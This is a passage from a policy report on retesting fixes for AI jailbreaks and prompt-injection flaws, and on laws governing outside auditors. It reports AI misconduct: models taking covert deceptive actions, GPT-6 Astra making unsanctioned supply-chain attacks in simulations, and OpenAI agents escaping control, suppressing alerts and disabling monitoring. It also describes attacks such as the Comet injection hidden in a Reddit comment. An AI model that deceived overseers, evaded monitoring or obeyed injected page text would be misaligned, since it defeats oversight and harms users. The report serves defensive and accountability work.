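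A jailbreak that works on five companies' models needs a single publication date. If the tester waits for the slowest company, that company can keep the other four companies' users uninformed indefinitely. On the agreed date, the tester can publish the success rate for each model, a general description of the method and each company's response, which puts the most pressure on companies that did nothing. The tester can withhold the exact prompts until they stop working on the main models or someone else publishes them. Developers could help by warning one another, as Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposes. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* has a similar rule for software, under which the company aims to inform every affected project before publishing a flaw they share.

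If a model gives accurate instructions for making a weapon, the tester should never publish the transcript. Even naming the model may lead people to try to get the instructions from it. The tester could therefore give the developer two weeks to block the answers before announcing anything, and then publish only the general subject, the failure rate and the developer's response. Experts who are authorized to handle such material can check the answers. The tester should keep the jailbreak that produced them secret for as long as it works on any model people can still use, which for an open-weight model may mean permanently.

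For other flaws in open-weight models, an embargo gives the developer time to prepare a safer version and hosting companies time to add filters. After that, extending the embargo helps little, since some people will keep the old copy anyway. If the flaw is a hidden trigger phrase that makes the model leak its users' data, the tester should publish the phrase so that everyone running the model can filter it out. If the flaw is a prompt that stops the model from refusing, publishing the exact words doesn't help users. It doesn't help attackers much either, because they can often remove the refusals themselves with a little extra training. The tester can therefore publish the success rate and share the prompt with researchers who ask for it.

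## Confirming that a flaw has been fixed

When a tester has agreed to wait for a repair before publishing, the developer usually announces that the repair is finished. Outsiders could check curl's fix by running the published commands against the new version. A chatbot's harmless answer to an old prompt is much weaker evidence of a fix, because it may be luck, or the company may have blocked only that wording. How much a retest can show depends partly on what the company changed.

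### Kinds of fix

| Fix | What a retest can establish | How the fix may lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on inputs or outputs | How often the filter blocks the tested inputs, and how many harmless ones it also blocks | The developer loosens the filter, or a new model words its answers in ways the filter misses |
| Changed instructions | How often the current model follows the new wording | Someone edits the system prompt, or the next model follows it less closely |
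| Removed permission or tool | Whether the system can still carry out the action by the routes tested | A new feature restores the permission or opens another route |
| Retraining | How often the new version fails on the tested tasks | The developer trains the next model differently, or the same training has less effect on it |
| Withdrawal | Whether the model still answers at the addresses that used to serve it | The company restores the model, or a hosting company keeps serving it |

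On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with strict safeguards against use in hacking. Researchers at Amazon found a prompting technique that bypassed the safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It restored access on July 1 with a new filter that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases.

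The withdrawal stopped the problem completely, but only for 19 days. Since then the fix has depended on the filter, which a developer can change without changing the model. Anthropic can adjust the "safety margin", the range of probably harmless requests that its filters block as a precaution. It also spent several weeks rewriting the rules of Fable 5's biology filter to allow more harmless questions, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. A retest done before such a change no longer describes the product, even though the model has the same name.

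New instructions are the quickest fix, but a model can fail to follow them, as OLMo could at DEF CON with instructions to refuse. They also protect only the product that contains them. If a developer adds a rule about dieting to its chatbot's system prompt, the rule doesn't protect users of a fitness app built on the same model.

Removing a permission is easier to verify because ordinary software enforces the change. If an email assistant can no longer send messages, no wording can make it send one, and a few attempts will show whether the block works. The tester still has to look for other routes to the same harm. In January 2026, the social network X announced curbs on the images that Grok could produce. NDTV's *Grok Creates Sexualised Images Even When Told Subjects Don't Consent*, a Reuters report, describes how nine reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and one another.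 Grok's public account no longer produced as many sexualized images, but the separate Grok chatbot still made them on request.

Fixing a flaw also doesn't remove what it has already produced. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that sexualised deepfakes were still on the platform. That does not prove Grok was still generating them, so a retest should check separately whether the system makes new images and whether the old ones are gone.

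To change the models' own behavior, OpenAI and Apollo Research retrained o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a rule against deception before acting. They then measured how often the models took "covert actions", deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini, though rare but serious failures remained. OpenAI cautions that the models may have become better at recognizing tests, so part of the drop could disappear in ordinary use.

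### Brave, Perplexity and the Comet browser

A repair that passes a retest can still be incomplete. In July 2025 the browser company Brave was comparing its own AI assistant with competing products, including Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity that can act on websites for its user. Artem Chaikin of Brave found that when a user asked Comet to summarize a page, it could obey instructions hidden in the page. In his demonstration, a hidden comment on the discussion site Reddit made Comet read the user's email and reveal what an attacker needed to take over the user's Perplexity account. Chaikin and Sahib give the dates in *Agentic Browser Security*.

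| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 25 | Brave finds the flaw and reports it |
| July 27 | Perplexity acknowledges the report and introduces a first fix |
| July 28 | Brave's retest shows that the fix is incomplete, and Brave sends more details |
| August 11 | Brave gives Perplexity one week's notice of publication |
| August 13 | Brave's final test suggests that the flaw is fixed |
| August 20 | Brave publishes |
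| After August 20 | Further tests show that Perplexity has not fully stopped this kind of attack, and Brave reports it again |

The first retest worked as intended, exposing a faulty fix within a day. The second led Brave to publish a description of an attack that Perplexity had not fully stopped. Brave does not say how many variants it tried on August 13 or which one later succeeded. That test may have been too narrow, or a later change to Comet may have weakened the fix. Brave competes with Perplexity, which gave it reason both to test hard and to publicize what it found.

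In October Brave published another flaw in Comet, which involved barely visible instructions in screenshots. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* reports that Brave announced on October 2 that it intended to publish, and did so on October 21. Willison said that day that Brave's post did not make clear whether the companies had mitigated the bugs it described.

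Chaikin and Sahib recommend, among other things, that a browser always ask for the user's confirmation before a sensitive step such as sending an email. A tester could verify this fix more easily than better detection of malicious text, because the request should appear no matter what the page contains.

### A retest in five steps

Suppose Ana found dangerous dieting advice in 12 of 200 answers, and the developer tells her that it has fixed the problem. She can check in five steps:

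1. Repeat the original prompts with the same settings, number of runs and grading rules. The graders should not know which answers came after the fix. If the API still offers the old version of the model, she should run that again too. If the old version now passes as well, the developer has probably changed something outside the model, such as a filter.
2. Try fresh variants that ask for the same thing in other words, in other languages or later in a conversation. She should not show them to the developer beforehand. If the old prompts pass but the new ones fail about as often as before, the developer has blocked her examples and left the behavior alone.
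3. Let a tester who knows how the fix works search for a way around it, and record the hours and attempts this takes.
4. Check that ordinary use still works. A chatbot that refuses every question about food would pass the first three steps, but a 15-year-old should still be able to ask about school lunches or where to get help for an eating disorder.
5. Repeat the test after each update to the model, its instructions or its filters. Since the provider may not announce every change, she should also repeat it at regular intervals, perhaps monthly.

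Ana can do most of this with an ordinary account, but for the third step she needs the developer to explain the fix. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how thorough such a search can be when the developer cooperates. From May 2025, the UK's AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, its internal rules and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also stopped banning the testers' accounts and switched off individual safeguards so that AISI could attack the others separately.

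AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week, and AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by correcting how it enforced its rules or by retraining its filters. OpenAI also kept a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks to measure whether its monitoring was improving.

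According to OpenAI, AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. AISI could still find universal jailbreaks toward the end of testing, but developing them required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. On the public service, those warnings would probably get an attacker banned before the attack was ready. When nobody can remove a flaw completely, measuring how much effort an attack takes is more useful than recording the flaw as "fixed" or "not fixed".

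A tester who knows how a fix works has an advantage over most attackers, so a successful attack may overstate the immediate danger. But attackers also learn how defenses work by probing them, so a retest should include a search for attacks adapted to the fix. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adapted attacks could get past defenses that had held up in their developers' own tests.

The fourth step matters because a stricter filter usually blocks more harmless requests too. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5's new filter blocks more of them during routine programming. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already called the model too restrictive before the change. Shortly after the model's first release, a writer asked it "What is protein?", and the system passed the question to a weaker model. Within days the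 same question got a normal answer, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Because the handling of harmless requests can change this quickly, testers have to repeat this check too.

A developer cannot assume that its next model will be at least as safe as the last one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra took unsanctioned actions in simulated hacking exercises more often than the earlier models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such actions, so the comparison is between the models themselves rather than the finished products.

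### How far the numbers go

Suppose Ana repeats her 200 runs and the number of failures falls from 12 to 1. The drop is very unlikely to be luck, because if the true rate were still 6 percent, she would see one failure or none in only about one of 17,000 such tests. But her 95 percent confidence interval for the new rate runs from roughly 0.1 to 2.8 percent, so the fix may have removed almost all of the failures or only slightly more than half.

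A tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. If one run fails, the total rises to about 4,700, and if two fail, to about 6,300. The next table shows how many failures could still occur after a test with no failures, for a chatbot that answers ten million similar questions a day.

| Runs without a failure | Rate is probably below | Failures a day this still allows |
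|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 150,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |

The same arithmetic applies to harmless requests. If the fix wrongly blocks an extra 1 percent of the ten million, 100,000 people a day don't get an answer they should have. Whether preventing 10,000 dangerous answers justifies this depends on how dangerous those answers are.

Testing a fix takes far fewer runs when the original attack was reliable. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built an attack on ChatGPT Agent that succeeded about half the time. If the attack still worked that often, five attempts in a row would all fail about 3 percent of the time. Five failures are good evidence that something has changed, though the attack might still succeed occasionally.

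When Reuters retested Grok, the chatbot still produced sexualized images, but the test was too small to establish whether it did so less often. Grok had produced them for 45 of 55 prompts (82 percent) in mid-January and did so for 29 of 43 (67 percent) at the end of the month. Reuters could not tell whether the model, the policy or chance was responsible for the drop, and xAI, which makes Grok, did not say what it had changed. If nothing had changed and the prompts were independent, a difference at least this large would appear about one time in ten. Reuters would have needed roughly 140 prompts in each batch for a good chance of confirming a drop of that size.

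Testers can repeat a test thousands of times when each run is a short chatbot answer, but not always when it is an agent's task. If one run of the task takes ten hours, 3,000 runs take 30,000 hours of model use. AISI offers a free tool, optstop, that keeps a test running where the results are uncertain and ends it where the estimates are precise or stable enough. Testers have to set the stopping rule in advance, because otherwise they could stop as soon as they like the result.

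A developer can also get a clean result by repeating a small test. Suppose the true failure rate is 1.5 percent. A test of 200 runs will show no failures about 5 percent of the time, but a developer that does the test five times has a 22 percent chance of at least one clean result. A report on a fix should therefore include every run since the fix went in.

All these figures assume that future inputs resemble the tested ones. Ana's 3,000 questions may represent what teenagers ask this month, but not what they will ask after a new diet becomes popular. The assumption fails for someone who adapts to the fix. If one phrasing in a million gets past a filter every time, 3,000 random phrasings have a 0.3 percent chance of including it. An attacker who finds that phrasing can keep using it and share it with others.

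If a filter blocks 99 percent of attempts, an attacker can get past it by repeating the same technique enough times. The technique reported for Fable 5 revealed little even when it worked. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it says the few answers still getting through may contain information but not enough detail to help an attacker. For more dangerous material, a filter with this block rate would need a second defense, such as suspending accounts that set off repeated warnings.

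### How seldom outsiders verify a fix

On October 22, 2026, CNA reported that OpenAI had told METR and Redwood Research it had patched all the vulnerabilities they found over the summer that affected its production safeguards. The two organizations said they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI's statement may well be true, but readers have only the company's word for it. The exercise had ended by then, and retesting would have required renewed access to the company's internal systems.

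Government testers can't always confirm a fix either, even though they usually have closer relationships with developers. AISI found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to give prohibited hacking help on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying that the final version worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Such a fault is easy to repair if the schedule leaves a few days for a second attempt.

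CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent combined two conventional software vulnerabilities with a way of hijacking the AI agent. OpenAI says it fixed the reported problems within one business day, but its account does not mention a retest by CAISI. An attack with several steps can fail because the company has blocked just one of them. A retest should therefore try each step separately, since an attacker may be able to combine any that still work with something new.

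The work on OpenAI's biological safeguards is an exception, because repeated testing was planned from the start. CAISI also tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the new filter was added. According to Anthropic's summary, CAISI's researchers found both versions "extraordinarily strong", but the summary includes no numbers, so readers cannot tell how much the new filter strengthened the safeguards.

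Most of the documented retests in these examples involve government bodies, though the examples are not a survey. Anthropic has promised to give the US government the safeguards it builds after significant jailbreaks, for independent testing. This promise does not let the researcher who reported a jailbreak check the fix.

Government access also depends on the developer's consent. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. OpenAI's refusal was temporary or partial, since AISI published results for GPT-6.2 Astra on December 1. But *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) states that those tests were run with the hacking safeguards disabled, so they measure what the models can do and cannot show whether repairs to the safeguards have held.

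### Who should pay, and when to close a case

Developers should normally pay for retests. They built the flawed system and earn money from it, while someone like Ana has already found the flaw at her own expense. If she also has to buy thousands of runs to check the repair, most fixes will go unchecked. Free use of the model may be enough for a minor flaw, but for a serious one the developer should also pay a fee, agreed in advance and owed whatever the result.

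The original tester knows the flaw best, but may want to defend the first finding or stay on good terms with the developer. For severe flaws, a second outsider should therefore search for ways around the fix, preferably someone the developer did not choose. Randomly assigning auditors was part of the reform that made them more accurate in the Gujarat experiment.

A company can also offer a bounty for defeating the fix. This attracts more people than a single contract, and the company pays only for successful attacks. Anthropic opened a HackerOne program for jailbreaks of Fable 5's hacking safeguards when it restored the model. But if nobody submits a successful attack, outsiders cannot tell whether the fix is strong or few people tried, so a bounty works better after a paid retest than in place of one.

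Some flaws deserve more effort than others. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many harmful tasks they work for, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others can obtain them. Testers could also use this scale to describe a partial fix. If a jailbreak that used to work on the first try now takes fifty tries, it is harder to use, but an attacker who succeeds gains as much as before.

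Developers should release a promising fix without waiting for a retest, because users benefit from it immediately. The public record can stay open in the meantime. Requiring an outside retest for every report would create a long queue, since there are few testers and many trivial flaws. Developers could reasonably close minor cases themselves if they mark them "fixed according to the developer". A severe flaw should count as closed only after an outsider has confirmed the fix, and the entry should include the tester's name, the date, the version and the number of runs.

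The developer should not be able to keep a severe case open indefinitely by refusing access, or close it by waiting for people to lose interest. OpenAI aims to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days. A developer could set a similar deadline for offering a retest once it announces a fix, and the record could include whether it met the deadline. For jailbreaks and prompt injection, testers should mark only the reported route as closed and leave the wider weakness open. In the Comet case, the record would have been marked "confirmed by Brave" on August 13 and "reopened" when the later tests showed the fix was incomplete.

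## What laws require and what they leave to private testers

None of the measures discussed here gives an uninvited tester a right of access, so if the developer tells Ana that it has fixed its chatbot's dieting advice, it doesn't have to let her verify that. Governments can still influence outside testing by encouraging it, requiring a developer to commission it, licensing or registering the testers, or testing AI systems themselves.

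| Measure | Effect on private testing | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories promise to have outsiders test their riskiest models | Voluntary to sign; the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since August |
| California SB 53 | Large developers must disclose how they use outside assessors | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
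| Illinois SB 315 | Requires annual independent audits | Audits begin in 2028 |
| California SB 813 | The state will designate qualified verifiers, but nobody has to hire them | Signed in September; criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register before selling certain audits | Signed in September; registry due by January 2029 |
| White House Accord | Six companies promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Signed on September 29; not legally binding |
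| FRONTIER Act | Would require annual audits, and licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Pending in the House; its sponsors are rewriting it |

Most of these measures concern catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act, for example, covers the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That definition would exclude a chatbot that harmed a thousand teenagers in separate incidents. Private testers remain one of the few outside checks on flaws that cause this kind of harm.

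### Disclosure in California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on September 29. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing those risks.

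A developer can comply by disclosing that it used no outside evaluators. If it does use them, it chooses them itself and can redact trade secrets from what it publishes. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Nolan (2025) reports in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* that the law also protects whistleblowers. This could help outside testers indirectly, because an employee may know that a published account of testing is false.

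New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach. Large developers must publish a framework and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state requires an audit, so an outsider may have no way to check whether a company follows its published framework. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028.

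### The European code

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The code's safety chapter applies to models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk.

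Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions. A company can skip outside testing if it shows that the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. It can also skip outside testing if it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception could matter a great deal because there are so few evaluators.

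Signatories promise that after releasing a model, they will give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to it, including its raw reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company chooses these evaluators by criteria it has published. It may not retaliate against those who follow the rules or, unless the case is exceptional, delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. OpenAI's 2025 contracts, by contrast, let testers publish only with its written approval.

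The full risk report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The public gets a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the AI Act up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, though breaking the code is not an offense in itself. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

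### California's rules for auditors

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws about auditors. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". Applicants must demonstrate expertise, explain their methods and manage conflicts of interest. They may accept market-rate payment from the company they assess, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

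Under the law's terms, no developer has to hire one of these organizations. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, calls the framework voluntary in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A company might still hire one because, if someone sues it over harm from its AI, an audit that followed the recognized standards counts as relevant evidence. That evidence is not conclusive, so a favorable report does not make the company immune from liability.

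An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to write standards for assessing AI systems, according to a California Assembly analysis. The signed law doesn't create the commission and directs the agency to consider existing standards. Verifiers must report their methods and any relevant changes in their funding to the agency and the legislature each year, but they don't have to publish what they found at a particular company.

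CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarizes the second law. By January 1, 2029, the agency must open a public registry of AI auditors. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. The public can report misconduct, and an auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration and be referred to the attorney general.

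SB 813 defines a covered audit as one of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so Ana could test a chatbot's dieting advice without registering. Registration shows that an auditor has given the state certain information and accepted its rules, not that its work is good. Designation under SB 813 is supposed to show expertise. MLex (2026) calls the two laws a likely preview of what other states will do in 2027.

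### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the wording of each:

- Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
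- An internal team that checks whether these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the document does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. The commitments quoted in the article also include no start date, penalty or duty to publish the auditor's findings.

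The auditor's task is also narrow, because checking that controls operate "as intended" does not show that they are sufficient. If a company intends to review only a tenth of its agents' activity, an auditor could confirm that it does so without considering the rest.

The accord makes outside assessment a shared commitment of six large companies, which evaluators can cite in negotiations. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the signatories also accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. But voluntary promises have a mixed record. Companies promised the White House third-party reporting in 2023, and Wang and colleagues gave them an average score of only 34.4 percent on that promise.

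### What the FRONTIER Act would change

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026. The bill would create two duties for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The table describes the bill as introduced.

| | Annual audit | Licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
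| From when | One year after the bill becomes law | One year after the government licenses the first verifier able to take on the work |
| What it examines | Whether the company followed its own safety framework | Whether that framework and the company's practices are adequate |
| Who chooses the tester | The developer, but neither side may have a financial interest in the other | The developer, from among the licensed organizations |
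| Reports | Summary and redacted report published within 30 days | At least every six months, to the government and the developer simultaneously |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

Both kinds of tester would have a legal right to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. This goes well beyond the agreed materials OpenAI gives its assessors. A company could still make auditors work on its premises and forbid them to copy documents. Verifiers would have to disclose any important limits on their access.

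The bill is less clear about how much of the annual audit the government would see. One clause gives officials a redacted report, but the general clause on redactions requires the company to send them an unredacted copy of anything it publishes in redacted form. The bill's sponsors should resolve this, because regulators need to read the removed text to judge whether a redaction was justified.

A verifier would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That requires estimating the probability of an event that may never have happened, and two competent verifiers could reach very different answers. The government could revoke a verifier's license if a model the verifier had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The verifier could keep its license if it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer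 did not carry out.

This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems. But catastrophes are rare, so a lax verifier could keep its license for years, and developers would be free to choose it. The factories in Gujarat also chose their auditors until the experiment assigned auditors at random. The bill partly addresses this danger. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), Congress's audit office would report every year on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry.

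The bill would take time to have any effect. If it became law in July 2027, the first annual audits would be due in July 2028. The government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and if it took all 180, the largest developers would not need a licensed verifier until 2029.

### The bill's prospects and the states

The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor as of September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

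Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what their AI legislation will look like. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for rules on the most advanced models. It expects the split between Congress and the White House to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

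The hardest dispute is over state laws. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targeted. On November 19, Trahan published a revised summary under which stricter state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the new text has not appeared.

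Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association wants one national standard because conflicting state rules are expensive, especially for smaller businesses. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Both spoke on a panel that Keith (2026) covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

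Developers could avoid much of the cost of audits without states abolishing their rules. SB 813 already directs California's agency to accept reports prepared for similar requirements where practicable. If other states did the same, a developer could commission one thorough audit and submit it in several states.

### Reporting exploited vulnerabilities in Europe

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act deals with conventional security. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of it, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also inform affected users.

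The law covers hardware and software sold in the EU, together with the maker's own remote services that a product needs in order to work. This affects AI products differently:

- A browser, phone app or toy with a built-in AI assistant is generally covered, including the maker's servers behind it.
- A chatbot that people use only through a website is generally not covered.
- An open-weight model that someone publishes for free outside any business is not covered. A commercial one may be, although it is debatable whether model weights alone count as software.

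The duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. A researcher's demonstration does not trigger it. EchoLeak would not have triggered it either, because Microsoft had no evidence of an attack. The law also does not cover biased answers or bad medical advice, because these can cause harm without anyone exploiting them.

The rest of the act applies from December 11, 2027, and will probably help outside testers more. Manufacturers will then need a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports, so a tester who finds a security flaw in a covered product can insist on a process for reporting it. Manufacturers that don't comply could be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover.

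### Private testers or public ones

The nonprofit Fathom (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act because it would create a competitive market of private verifiers. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that AI is hard to measure and "moves faster than any law can keep up with". The government would set the goal, and verifiers would compete to develop better ways of checking whether it is met. Fathom has a stake in the outcome because it developed this model, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of California's bill.

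Private testers can move faster than legislatures. Two weeks after receiving the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR sent Anthropic a draft review, while California's registry may not open until 2029. Private testers are also less affected by changes of government, because they can keep studying a subject such as bias after an election if their donors agree. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A few months later the US government turned its own AI Safety Institute into CAISI, presenting the change as a break with excessive regulation.

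Critics of relying on private testers point out that such testers cannot make a company open its records or delay a release. Their influence depends on whether companies invite them and on what they can publish. SecureBio had to accept four days with Astra, and concern about future invitations influenced how the Hugging Face investigators wrote their report.

However, AISI and CAISI have much the same problem. Neither has a legal right to test a model before its release, so both negotiate with developers for access. Their advantages include public money and the ability to work with classified information about weapons. Companies have sometimes given them more access, as OpenAI did when it shared prototypes of its biological safeguards with AISI. But a government tester can make serious mistakes, as AISI did in its hacking exercises.

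Whether testers are backed by an authority with legal power matters more than who employs them. Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office has been able since August 2026 to demand information from developers, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. These experts could come from private organizations, but they would not need the developer's invitation. If the Office finds a serious risk, the Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

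The United States has stopped a model through export controls, which led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5. The government acted within three days of the model's release, much faster than any outside tester could have. But the measure was crude, because controls aimed at foreign nationals ended access for everyone. People who worry about giving officials the power to stop a release can reasonably cite this case.

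The FRONTIER Act would combine private testing with a more limited power of this kind. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary renewed it on new findings. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

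Fathom, a leading advocate of private verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to act earlier, by pressing companies to close known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but the bill's definition of an incident might exclude that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers incidents outside structured testing, in systems offered to third parties. The attack began during a test of an unreleased model.

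### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", given OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and used unfair business practices, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

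Bonta's office had served OpenAI in October with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These self-reported cases do not amount to 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The three outside investigators, by contrast, had to keep to the dates OpenAI set and could not force it to disclose earlier incidents.

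The attorney general can also ask a court to order OpenAI to change its practices. California has asked for that, for any profits from the alleged misconduct, and for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count differently, for example by the number of customers misled, but the order and the loss of profits seem likely to matter more.

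Both of California's claims rest on law that applies to any business, so the state did not need a special AI law. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would preserve generally applicable state laws. The disadvantage of relying on these laws is that the state usually acts after the damage is done. The suit came four months after the attack, and no court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

OpenAI says California's suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a spokesperson points to the technical and independent reports the company has published and to its stronger safeguards. The complaint cites some of the company's disclosures, including one that its agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers may conclude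 that disclosure is risky and invite fewer outsiders to test their systems. A state can reduce that danger by being more lenient with companies that disclose voluntarily, while still subpoenaing those that hide incidents.

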